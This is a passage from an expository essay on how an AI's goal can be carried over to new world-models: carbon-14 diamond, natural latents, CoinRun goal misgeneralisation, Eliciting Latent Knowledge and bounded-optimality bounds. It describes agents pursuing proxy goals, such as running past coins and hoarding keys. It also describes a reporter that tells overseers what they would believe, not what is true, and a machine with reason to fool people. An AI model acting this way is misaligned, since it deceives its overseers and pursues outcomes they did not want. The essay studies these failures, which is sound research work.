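which makes v equal to 10. Two requirements that both look like ways of leaving the goal alone therefore jointly imply that carbon-14 counts in full. An agent that excludes carbon-14 has to give one of them up. It can keep ordinary diamond at 10 and let the sealed crate fall to 5, or keep the crate at 6 and raise ordinary diamond to 12. (An agent that cares only about diamond would make the same choices either way, but one that also valued a crate of rubies at 11 would not.)

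The value of v matters when someone offers to exchange the sealed crate for one that certainly contains carbon-14 diamond. If ordinary diamond stays at 10, the sealed crate is worth 5 + 0.1v, so the agent should accept if v is more than about 5.6. Its old attitudes don't settle whether it should accept.

Karni and Vierø assume that the agent's ranking of gambles over known consequences stays the same as its awareness grows, so its old values stay fixed. But somebody must first decide whether carbon-14 diamond is an instance of the old consequence "diamond" or a new consequence. It is worth 10 if it is the old one, and could be worth anything if it is new. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, similarly argues that we need an account of how the agent's set of possibilities changes before we can say how its probabilities should extend to the new set.

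Steele and Stefánsson deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, you wonder whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, in French or in German. You then realise that the language could be easy or difficult. The owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You therefore become more confident that the film is a thriller rather than a comedy, although you have only split your old possibilities into finer ones. The same could happen with the crate. If a radiation counter had been clicking beside it and the agent had dismissed the clicks as a fault, learning about carbon-14 would give the agent a reason to raise the probability of diamond relative to quartz.

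Defenders could say that the agent here first becomes aware of a distinction, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and then learns something in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because the second step would be a spontaneous change of mind without new evidence. This objection would be weaker for the crate, where the clicks are evidence that the agent already had but couldn't interpret. Others have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old states. Schipper (2025) shows that an agent with slight doubts about its own prior may not appear to follow reverse Bayesianism, because becoming aware of something can lead it to switch to a different prior.

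Steele and Stefánsson go further and conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows. A new distinction can alter how an agent understands its old propositions, so there is no clear line between the beliefs it affects and the rest. Values seem open to the same problem. Someone who cares more about dogs than pigs might reverse that ranking after considering for the first time how well each animal solves problems. They would have a new reason to compare the animals differently, even though they hadn't learned that either animal is something other than they thought. Still, Steele and Stefánsson allow that reverse Bayesianism may be defensible in the narrower settings its supporters had in mind. An agent could reasonably keep its old rankings until a new distinction gives it a reason to change them.

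### Model splintering

Armstrong's idea of a splintered reward, one with several conflicting natural translations, is part of his wider theory of "model splintering", which he introduced in 2020 and which applies to any concept. People, for example, once valued honour as one thing, but it has since split into several more specific ideas, and it isn't clear how much of the old value should carry over to each.

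An early version of the theory, *Technical model refinement formalism*, also gives a test for whether a new model is a refinement of the old one. The agent uses q, the map from new environments to old ones, and the new model's probabilities, Q\*, to answer questions posed in the old terms:

$$Q^{*}_{0}(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^{*}\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big)$$

E₁ and E₂ are sets of old environments, and q⁻¹ gives all the new environments that correspond to them. The new model passes if its predictions for these environments are at least as good as the old model's, by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. A model can pass and still splinter a concept. For example, inertial mass has no single natural translation between Newtonian mechanics and general relativity.

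Whether the old goal settles the value of carbon-14 diamond depends on q. If q ignores neutrons, it maps carbon-14 diamond to the old "diamond", and the translated reward must give it full value. If q covers only the kinds of atom that the designers had encountered, it doesn't cover carbon-14, and the translated reward doesn't have to match the old one for carbon-14 diamond. The agent could then reward a mixture of two readings, with weight w on counting every atom with six protons and 1 − w on counting only those of ordinary weight. Every choice of w gives ordinary diamond its old value of 10, but a crate of carbon-14 diamond is worth 10w.

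The order of discoveries can also hide the ambiguity. An agent might meet carbon-14 while its model still tracks only protons. The natural extension is to count it, since nothing in the model sets it apart. When the agent later adds neutrons to its model, the natural translation is to keep counting protons. Neither step looks ambiguous, but an agent that went straight from the original model to the final one would find two natural translations. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against the situations in which the agent first acquired its goal, and not only against the previous model.

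An agent can also fail in a new situation without any splintering. If a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs, it may call a white cat a dog. This is a mistake, because the people who labelled the pictures would have had no trouble with the white cat. Armstrong similarly distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. People can supply the missing detail, but underdefined preferences require some way of resolving the ambiguity. He doubts that there is a finished moral system for an agent to approximate, and thinks people mostly start with partial rules and extend them as new cases arise.

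### Whether there is a true boundary to find

AI safety researchers have debated a related question, whether a program could learn to extend a human concept automatically. The program would start with a predictor, which forecasts what sensors will record, and with people's answers to some easy cases of a question such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" It would then look for a reporter, a procedure that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers the question in other cases. One definition of this task, called automated ontology identification, requires a guarantee that the reporter will never answer yes when the true answer is no and will correctly answer yes in at least one case beyond the easy ones.

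These guarantees appear modest, but they might be enough to answer every case. Whenever the reporter gives a new yes, we could add that case to the easy ones, train another predictor and find another reporter. None of the yes answers would be wrong, so neither would the combined set. If this process stops only when there is nothing left to add, it ends with the right answer to every case, starting from a finite number of human answers. (Nobody has shown that the process would get that far.)

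Sceptics find this result implausible because how we should extend a concept depends on what people want it for. Suppose a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs would all look normal, but it would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. We wouldn't want a program to call this dog healthy, but a mirror-image diamond is still a good diamond. To treat the two cases differently, a program needs information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, yet its examples contained only factual answers about easy cases. Having the program stop before it reaches strange cases doesn't remove the difficulty, because it would have to identify which cases are strange in the relevant way. The sceptics suspect that automated ontology identification from such limited examples is impossible, but they haven't proved it.

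The main reply is that the argument assumes every case has a true yes or no answer. The definition originally covered only questions with objective answers, so it excluded cases where the meaning of the question is unclear. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" when someone has taken the diamond apart and put it back together, and a planner could still choose plans for which the answer is a clear yes. The process might also stop early, after reaching everything that follows safely from the examples.

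This reply defeats the claim of impossibility, at least as it stands. If some case has no true answer, a promise never to answer it wrongly is empty, so the guarantees can't show that a program would find one. But the reply doesn't solve the practical problem of recognising where the clear cases end. The dog is also a poor example of a missing boundary. Its owner would call it unhealthy on learning that it couldn't eat, so the preference existed but nobody had spelled it out. Carbon-14 is different, because the program's designers might know everything about carbon-14 and still have no answer.

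### An agent that looks for edge cases

A natural response is that unclear cases don't affect clear ones. A maximiser could make ordinary diamonds, which are clearly diamonds, without settling whether carbon-14 counts. This approach works well for people, who only occasionally meet borderline cases.

An optimiser may meet edge cases much more often, because it chooses what to make. Suppose it has a stockpile of carbon-14, which it can turn into 15 tonnes of diamond with the energy it would need to make 10 tonnes of ordinary diamond. If it interprets "diamond" to include all carbon isotopes, it will make the carbon-14 diamond. Its entire output will then be an edge case that its designers almost never encountered. There may also be many kinds of edge case. If there are 20 borderline materials, each with an independent 10% chance of taking less energy to make than ordinary diamond, the chance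 that at least one takes less is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The response does better if the agent keeps all the faithful readings instead of adopting one. It could score each plan by the reading that gives the lowest score. Ordinary diamond then scores 10 and carbon-14 diamond scores 0, so the agent makes ordinary diamond and gives up a possible 15 tonnes. Or it could give the inclusive reading a weight w and make carbon-14 diamond only if 15w is more than 10, which means w above about 0.67. If Putnam is right that there is a fact about what the word referred to, w can be the probability that the inclusive reading is correct. If there is no such fact, choosing w means choosing what to value. The agent could also ask people about unclear cases, though their answers may be new decisions too.

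Judging each plan by the reading of the goal that scores it lowest works only if the set of readings is limited. "Carbon atoms that formed their bonds before today" agrees with the old goal on every diamond that already exists, but if the agent includes this reading, every plan to make new diamond scores 0. The agent therefore needs a standard for excluding contrived readings, which Armstrong's undefined word "natural" was supposed to provide.

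The diamond maximiser can avoid making things that may not be diamonds. But chimpanzees already exist, so anyone deciding whether to clear their forest has to assign a weight to their interests, even if that weight is zero.

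## Whether learned categories match the things a goal refers to

Carbon-14 and chimpanzees are hard cases because they lie at the edge of a category, but most stones either are diamonds or obviously aren't. If the world itself divides into such clear categories, a machine that learns about stones could arrive at the same category as its designers without anyone defining it. A diamond maximiser that learned Û from examples would then still have a goal about diamond.

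John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. When people describe something, they usually summarise what matters at a distance from it. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know a lorry's weight but not the positions of its atoms. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and many kinds of mind would converge on roughly the same ones.

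### Goals about things a person infers

People value trees, cars and other people, but they don't sense any of these directly. Their eyes receive light and they infer a tree from it, so the tree is a latent variable in their model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values are mostly functions of latent variables. People also care about the actual values of these variables, not just their estimates. You might want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even if you will never find out.

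A machine whose goal is to help you needs to identify what in its own model corresponds to "person" and "happy". De Blanc's agent had a similar problem when it changed ontology, but it had access to both models. Here one of the models is in your head, and neither the machine nor its designers can read it. The machine's model may also have no counterpart for what you value, as in Wentworth's example of someone who cares whether ghosts are happy.

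Asking people what they prefer does not avoid the problem. Suppose a machine shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give a low rank to worlds where they notice mass graves, but they don't notice a massacre that the pictures leave out. The machine may conclude that people want massacres kept out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but people can't work out all the consequences, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world at all. A premodern thinker could hardly have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering. Watching what people do can also miss things they care about, because they may care about strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

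Even a machine with perfect information about your values could have no way to apply them in its own ontology. Demski separates this problem from several related ones in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). One is that people lack the time and memory to work out what their own values imply. Another is that many combinations of beliefs and values fit the same behaviour. Preferring the simplest combination doesn't help, because it can give you someone's values with the sign reversed, as Armstrong showed.

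Demski's example is depression. People talk about it as a single thing with many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A machine that models all the links between these problems may have no variable for depression itself. The machine shouldn't aim to convince people that their depression has gone, and it would be less effective if it used their cruder model. It could look for the best translation between its model and theirs, but Demski points out that there may not be a good one.

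He suggests that the machine should use models that, by people's own standards, track the things they care about. You might trust a brilliant psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed you are more than your own, even if you don't understand her theory. You want her estimate to match the truth, not just your own estimate. A machine that aimed to match your estimate would have a reason to fool you.

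This seems a sensible way to decide whose standards apply, since the values belong to the people the machine is helping. But it is demanding for them, because they have to judge whether a machine tracks the truth when they can't check its answers. They may not trust their own reactions either. Demski imagines people who explain honesty and family duty as ways of pleasing their ancestors' ghosts. If they learned there were no ghosts, they would be much like the Christian who loses her faith, and might want help deciding which of these values to keep.

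Ghosts and depression are unusually hard cases. Wentworth thinks "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien could find, because you can learn something about other trees by examining one.

### Two conditions for a shared category

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell give this thought a mathematical form. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be. She gets one if Λ meets two conditions:

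$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Λ satisfies mediation (left) if the two parts are independent of each other given Λ, and redundancy (right) if either part alone is enough to work out Λ. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

A sealed container holds argon at a uniform but unknown temperature, and X₁ and X₂ are the positions and velocities of all the atoms in two separate cubic millimetres of the gas. If the atoms in one region are moving fast, those in the other probably are too. But once you know the temperature, learning about the atoms in one region barely helps you predict those in the other, so temperature mediates between them. Temperature is also redundant, because you can estimate it from either region alone. At room temperature and normal pressure, each region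 contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, and their average energy gives the temperature with a typical error of less than two-millionths of a degree.

Suppose Alice explains both regions by their temperature, while Bob has never heard of temperature and explains them by the typical speed of the atoms. Her temperature is proportional to the square of his speed, so his 433 metres per second corresponds to her 300 kelvin. Any other latent Bob could use must also determine the temperature. It has to make the two regions independent, so it must contain whatever information they share, and they share the temperature because either region reveals it.

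Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the complete state of region 1 as his latent, because once he knows it, he can learn nothing more about region 2 from region 1. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, so she must be able to work it out from region 1 alone. By the same argument, she must also be able to work it out from region 2 alone.

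### How much error the guarantee allows

Real categories meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits. Redundancy error is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after you see one part, while mediation error is the information that the parts still share once you know Bob's. With H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the bound is

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \leq \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

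In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. She initially considers every possible bias equally likely. The flips are independent given the coin's bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The bias therefore determines that side to within about 0.12 bits.

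The 0.12 bits is an average, so it may hide large errors. For a yes-or-no category, it could mean a 1.6% chance of error in every case, or complete uncertainty about 12% of cases and none about the rest. Carol's uncertainty is mostly concentrated in the second way, because it comes from coins that are almost fair. For an agent that mostly acted in the uncertain cases, the average would understate the uncertainty.

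The two conditions can also conflict. If Alice rounds the argon's temperature to the nearest hundredth of a degree, she will get the same figure from both regions except about once in 6,000 tries. But the regions still share finer digits that her figure leaves out, so they aren't fully independent given that figure. If she keeps digits down to a billionth of a degree, she can't determine the last few from either region. Rounding to a hundredth is safer for translation, because the bound depends on Alice's redundancy error and Bob's mediation error.

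### What the agents must already share

Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into two parts and on their predictions about those parts. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts, and the parts are independent once you know that value.

The choice of parts affects which categories the diamond maximiser learns. Suppose it takes two chips from each stone and measures their hardness and sparkle. Diamond and the lookalike give the same readings, so a natural latent over those readings would put them in one category. If it also measures how the atoms in each chip bond, the two stones fall into different categories. Natural latents may therefore match the designers' category, but only if the measurements reveal the differences that U depends on. No measurement taken outside the sealed vault reveals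 whether it contains diamond or glass.

The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. If Bob's latent is the complete state of region 1, Alice's temperature is a function of it, but Bob may never have calculated an average energy, and finding the function could take a lot of computation. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

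Another open question was how common natural latents are. Wentworth and Lorell had previously used a looser version, called a stochastic natural latent, in which each part only has to give as much information about the latent as both parts together. In a reader's example, the temperature affects whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you've looked at the mirror, checking your skin adds almost no information about the temperature, though you still don't know exactly what it is. The looser condition is easier to test for in data, but *Natural Latents* uses the stricter one because it gives a more satisfying guarantee.

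In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that if the looser kind of latent exists approximately, so does the stricter kind, with comparable error. In the example, the stricter latent would be whether the temperature is one at which mirrors fog, provided that goose pimples start at about the same temperature. Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), report that they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours of work on the proof. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair it, but they announced a new proof in August 2026. Whether the result holds affects how often we should expect the theorem about Alice and Bob to apply, but not the theorem itself, which assumes the stricter conditions.

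A newer theory, Sam Eisenstat's condensation, has similar aims. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) introduces it and compares it with Wentworth's work. The theory concerns how to organise a description of the world so that an agent can retrieve only the parts it needs for a particular question, which is a natural concern for a bounded agent. Eisenstat also tries to show that agents who agree about a few observable quantities will also share more abstract concepts.

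### Evidence that learners converge

Babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Picking out one meaning from a million candidates takes about 20 bits of information, and four yes-or-no examples supply at most 4, so a baby must do most of the narrowing before hearing the word. *Natural Latents* cites this as evidence of convergence, along with the apparent presence of human concepts inside neural networks and engineers' success in merging networks. It also cites work by Huh and colleagues (2024) suggesting that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

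Wentworth and Lorell also offer a theoretical reason to expect this, though as an intuition rather than a theorem. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for everything the parts share, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it when predicting one part from another.

The evidence is encouraging but falls short of what a diamond maximiser needs. Networks trained on human writing and photographs learn from data that people have already organised using human categories, so they might share those categories even if the world doesn't favour them. Merged networks often descend from the same network, so we would expect them to be similar. Two networks could also represent nearly everything alike but differ on the category a goal refers to.

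### A coin at the end of the level

An agent can also have the right category in its model and still pursue something else. The best-known experiments on this problem make clear how the failure works, but they are several years old and use small networks playing simple video games, so they can't show how often more capable systems would fail.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. Only the coin gave a reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new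 environment but pursues the wrong goal.

An agent running to the end will hit some coins by accident, so its results need to be compared with a baseline. A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. A baseline agent got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent did 3.63% better. That small advantage could come from avoiding lava and monsters.

Langosco and colleagues then examined the agent's two components, one that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently learned to associate the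 wall with reward, while the other component had learned to move right. A single agent can therefore have two stand-ins for its goal that differ from each other as well as from the goal.

They also wanted to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. In a small grid world, they compared two explanations of an agent's path: it was heading for some goal square, or it was following movement rules with no goal. An agent that went to the goal's old location was goal-directed with probability 0.9999, while the probability was only about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. This supports the idea that the first agent had replaced its goal, but the calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

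In CoinRun, agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that had seen coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Agents needed more varied training in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. They kept relying on that location until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. So it is hard to know in advance how much variety will be enough.

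Sometimes the training doesn't make clear what the goal was. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about the shape, and nothing in the training showed that they did.

The CoinRun results don't show whether the agents failed to represent coins or recognised them but attached no value to them. The experiment with 2% random coins shows that such networks can learn to pick out coins, but agents that never needed to might not have done so. An agent that lacks the category needs experience that separates coins from the ends of levels, while one that already has it needs a signal that coins are the goal. Natural latents help only with whether the category exists, so an agent could share our concept of a coin and still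 not pursue coins.

The 2023 experiment also included an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information, and it reportedly generalised correctly. This suggests that an agent can use unlabelled experience to distinguish possible goals that its training had not.

### Inferring one value from another

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to open chests with keys, rewarding them for each chest opened. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The agents learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. In the test levels, which had twice as many keys as chests, they still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Some even tried to collect the keys shown in the on-screen inventory.

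*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that a machine could avoid such errors by learning why people value things. People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour could reveal, so a machine has to generalise from a small sample, which the paper calls the value generalisation problem. People make such generalisations all the time. For example, you have probably never seen how Emmanuel Macron's cousin behaves around scorpions, but you can be confident that this person doesn't want one in the bedroom, because you can assume they value their health.

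In this account, the value of an outcome o is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \big[\mathbb{E}(V(x_i) \mid o) - \mathbb{E}(V(x_i) \mid \neg o)\big]$$

where r(o) is how much someone values o for its own sake, and each bracket is the difference that o makes to the expected value of some further outcome. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine reduces her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine is then worth −1 − (−3), or 2, to her. If she also dislikes the injection by 0.5, its total value is 1.5. If she were already immune, only the dislike would remain.

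An agent that represented keys this way would value another key only while it expected to have more chests than keys. An ordinary utility function loses this information because it records how much someone values an outcome but not why.

This could let a machine learn much more from a few examples, particularly about unprecedented events such as new kinds of catastrophe. But every chain of reasons ends in something the person values for its own sake, and the machine still has to find that thing in its own model. If it misidentifies health, it will also get vaccines and scorpions wrong. The chain may also contain the person's false beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they think it is harmless.

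### Reporting the truth or what people would believe

If a trained model does contain the right category, designers could try to read it out and attach the goal to it. They would do this with a reporter, which answers questions using a predictor's internal computations. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes the main difficulty. One reporter might translate what the predictor has worked out about a diamond in a vault. Another might calculate what a person watching the vault's camera would believe, and report that. The two give the same answer whenever the person is right.

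Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have modelled the theft in detail. The reporter that translates would report that the diamond is gone, while the one that simulates the viewer would report that it is still there. If the designers trained the reporter only on cases that people had judged correctly, the training data would not favour the translator.

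Training might even favour the simulator, if it is easier to learn. If the translator takes 50 more bits to write as a program, a prior like AIXI's would favour the simulator by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, and further examples on which they agree would not change this ratio. The simulator may need little extra code because a predictor has to model people anyway if they affect what it predicts. The translator's length depends on how the predictor represents diamond. It could be short if the predictor has a single internal variable for diamond, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest. If the predictor tracks only atoms, the translator would need a general rule for finding diamonds among them.

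Mistakes in the training answers make this worse. If people label 10,000 cases and a trick fools them in 100, the translator's answers differ from 100 labels, while the simulator's match them all. Designers can give people better instruments, but a more sophisticated trick may make those give false readings too. Removing every case where people might be wrong removes the misleading labels, but leaves only cases where both reporters give the same answers.

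Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered many ways to make training select the translator and found a possible counterexample to each. They were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, so their failure doesn't show that ordinary training would usually produce the simulator. Demski's standard, that a machine's estimates should match the truth rather than our estimates, implies that we want the translator, but it doesn't provide a way to train one, because the labels come from what people believe.

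A diamond maximiser that used the simulator as its Û would value a photograph in front of the camera as highly as a diamond in the vault, even if its predictor distinguished the two.

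## Approximation judged by how much value it loses

The diamond maximiser ended up with 8 tonnes less diamond because it relied on the cheap assay. The assay put plan B 3 tonnes ahead of plan A, but its errors favoured B by 11 tonnes, so A was actually better by 8. If Û is never more than ε away from U, an agent making one choice can lose at most 2ε, because at worst it overrates the plan it picks by ε and underrates the best plan by ε.

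Researchers in bounded rationality usually judge an approximation by how much of U the agent loses by acting on Û, and by whether its machine could run a program that loses less. The measure is the same whether the agent treats Û as a belief about U, a translated goal or a habit.

### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) argues that older standards of rationality are either impossible for a machine to meet or not worth meeting. Perfect rationality is impossible in all but trivial environments, because choosing an action takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually reach the choice that was right when it started thinking, but a chess program could meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. A third standard requires the agent to find the best computation to run before each decision,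 but this is often harder than the decision itself.

They compare whole programs instead. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l. A bounded-optimal agent runs

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in L} V(l, M, E)$$

For example, a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. At least one of them has the best expected score at tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

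Russell and Subramanian treat U as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program doesn't have to represent U. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, gives an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. You can catch a ball without calculating its path. If you move so that the angle between you and the ball stays within a certain range, you will end up where it lands.

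By this standard, a program that uses only the quick assay could be the best one for making diamonds, if lookalike stones are rare and the machine is too slow for a better test. It also makes no difference whether the program treats the assay as evidence or as the goal, unless some environments in E contain a geologist who gives a warning. So bounded optimality doesn't determine which goal the agent has, but it does give designers a reason to care which one it is, because an agent that can respond to corrections will do better in environments where somebody offers them.

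Strict bounded optimality depends on every detail of the machine, so a trivial saving in running time could disqualify an otherwise excellent program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V\* be a program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and let kM be the same machine made k times faster. A program l meets the weaker standard if there is some fixed k for which

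$$V^*(l, kM, n, E) \geq V^*(l', M, n, E)$$

for every rival program l′ and every n above some threshold. In other words, a faster machine is all that l needs to match any rival in hard environments. This is useful unless k is enormous. They also show how to build a program that meets the standard without knowing its deadline, by running programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and so on, one after another. In their example, it needs a machine four times faster to match a program designed for the actual distribution of deadlines.

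### When more thinking is worth the delay

The value of a computation is how much it improves the agent's choice on average, minus the value lost in the time it takes. An agent that gives the geologist's warning a probability of 0.2 expects 10 tonnes from plan B, or 11.4 if it can first find out whether the stone is real. Suppose it can find out by computing, but each hour of delay loses 0.5 tonnes. The agent should run a two-hour computation, which leaves an expected 10.4 tonnes, but if the computation would take four hours, leaving 9.4, it should go ahead with B unchecked. Russell and Subramanian prove that when each unit of time loses a fixed amount of value, c, the best program runs the available procedure with the highest q − ct, where t is the time the procedure takes and q is the expected quality of its decision.

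When a deadline is uncertain, it helps to have a rough answer ready. In one of their examples, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 10 seconds. An agent that runs only the slowest procedure has a 30% chance of finishing, so its expected quality is 0.21. If it runs the fastest procedure and then the middle one, its expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.25. They also simulated a mail sorter that had to read each address before the next letter arrived. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

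Deciding whether to compute also takes computing. *Bounded Rationality* considers someone who can turn left, turn right, or sit down and calculate which is better. If calculating uses up anything of value, turning left or turning right generally has a higher expected utility than calculating. This is correct for an ideal agent, because its probabilities already take account of everything the calculation could show. A bounded agent might learn something from calculating, but estimating how much that was worth would take another calculation, and so on. Optimising over programs avoids this regress because the designer chooses the rule for when to stop thinking along with the rest of the program.

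The designer then needs to know how good each procedure is. A system can learn its procedures from experience. Russell and Subramanian show that if these procedures are within ε of the best available, and the system's estimates of their quality are within ε_q, the resulting program probably loses no more than ε + 2ε_q. But the system has to observe the utility of each training episode. If it records the assay score instead, the guarantee applies to Û.

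### Small errors over many steps

An agent that makes many decisions can repeat a small error at every step. The standard model is a Markov decision process, in which each action brings a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount factor γ of 0.99. The largest possible discounted total is then 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. V\*(s) is the highest expected discounted total from state s. A bounded agent has only an estimate of V\*, and chooses the action with the highest sum of the immediate reward and γ times the average estimate for the next state.

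If the estimate is within ε of V\* in every state, Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The agent can lose up to 2γε in a single decision, since it may overrate one next state by ε and underrate another by the same amount. It can make a similar mistake at every later step, and the bound is the discounted sum of these losses. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the agent loses at most 1.98 out of a possible 100. If its reward estimates may also be wrong by up to 0.01, the bound rises to 3.98.

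This is reassuring, but an ε of 0.01 is only a ten-thousandth of the largest possible total. If the estimates were wrong by 1% of that total, ε would be 1 and the bound would be 198, more than the agent could lose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the bound "pessimistic but finite".

The agent can't calculate ε without knowing V\*, but it can check whether its estimates are consistent with one another by looking one step ahead and recalculating each state's value. If no value changes by more than δ, every estimate is within δ/(1 − γ) of V\*. With δ = 0.01, the bound is again 198. Singh and Yee mention that others had derived tighter versions. For instance, one can show that the value the agent achieves is also within δ/(1 − γ) of its estimate, so its loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 2. However, the check uses the agent's own reward figures, so an agent that scores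 stone with the cheap assay could have perfectly consistent estimates and still fill a warehouse with the lookalike.

A small loss doesn't always mean that the agent nearly achieved its goal either, as Singh and Yee point out. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a vault ten steps away and nothing otherwise. If γ is 0.5, reaching the vault is worth 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so an agent that never gets there loses only that much value.

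Without discounting, errors can grow faster than the length of the plan. *Sub-Goal Trees* (Jurgenson, Avner and colleagues, 2020) studies shortest paths in settings without chance. If an agent builds a path of N steps one step at a time, small errors in its calculations can add up to a total proportional to N², because it relies N times on an estimate of the remaining distance, and each estimate may be wrong by an amount proportional to N. Doubling the length of the path can therefore quadruple the loss.

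They propose choosing a midpoint for the path first, then a midpoint for each half, and so on. The agent relies on its least accurate estimates just once, and the extra cost of the path is at most 4N log₂(N)ε. For a path of 1,024 steps, that is 40,960ε, whereas N²ε is over 1,000,000ε. The value lost to the same kind of approximation can therefore vary greatly with how the agent plans.

### Treating similar states as one

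Coarse-graining brings in another source of error. An agent that merges states has to plan in the merged model, so its values may be wrong before it acts on them. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, consider merging two states only if, for every action, the best totals the agent could get after taking it are within ε of each other. The agent finds the best policy for the merged model and follows it in the original one. They prove that it loses at most

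$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors that build up in the merged model's values, and the other comes from acting on those values at every step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, but the largest possible loss is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. It becomes informative only when ε is below 0.005, and guaranteeing a loss of no more than 2 requires an ε of at most 0.0001.

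Agents don't usually know the best totals in advance, so Abel and colleagues also consider merging states with similar rewards and transition probabilities. The bound on the loss from this method has (1 − γ) cubed in the denominator and grows with the number of states. For 1,000 states and the same γ and ε, it is about 20 million. But in their experiments on a variety of simple environments, the models were much smaller and the losses were modest.

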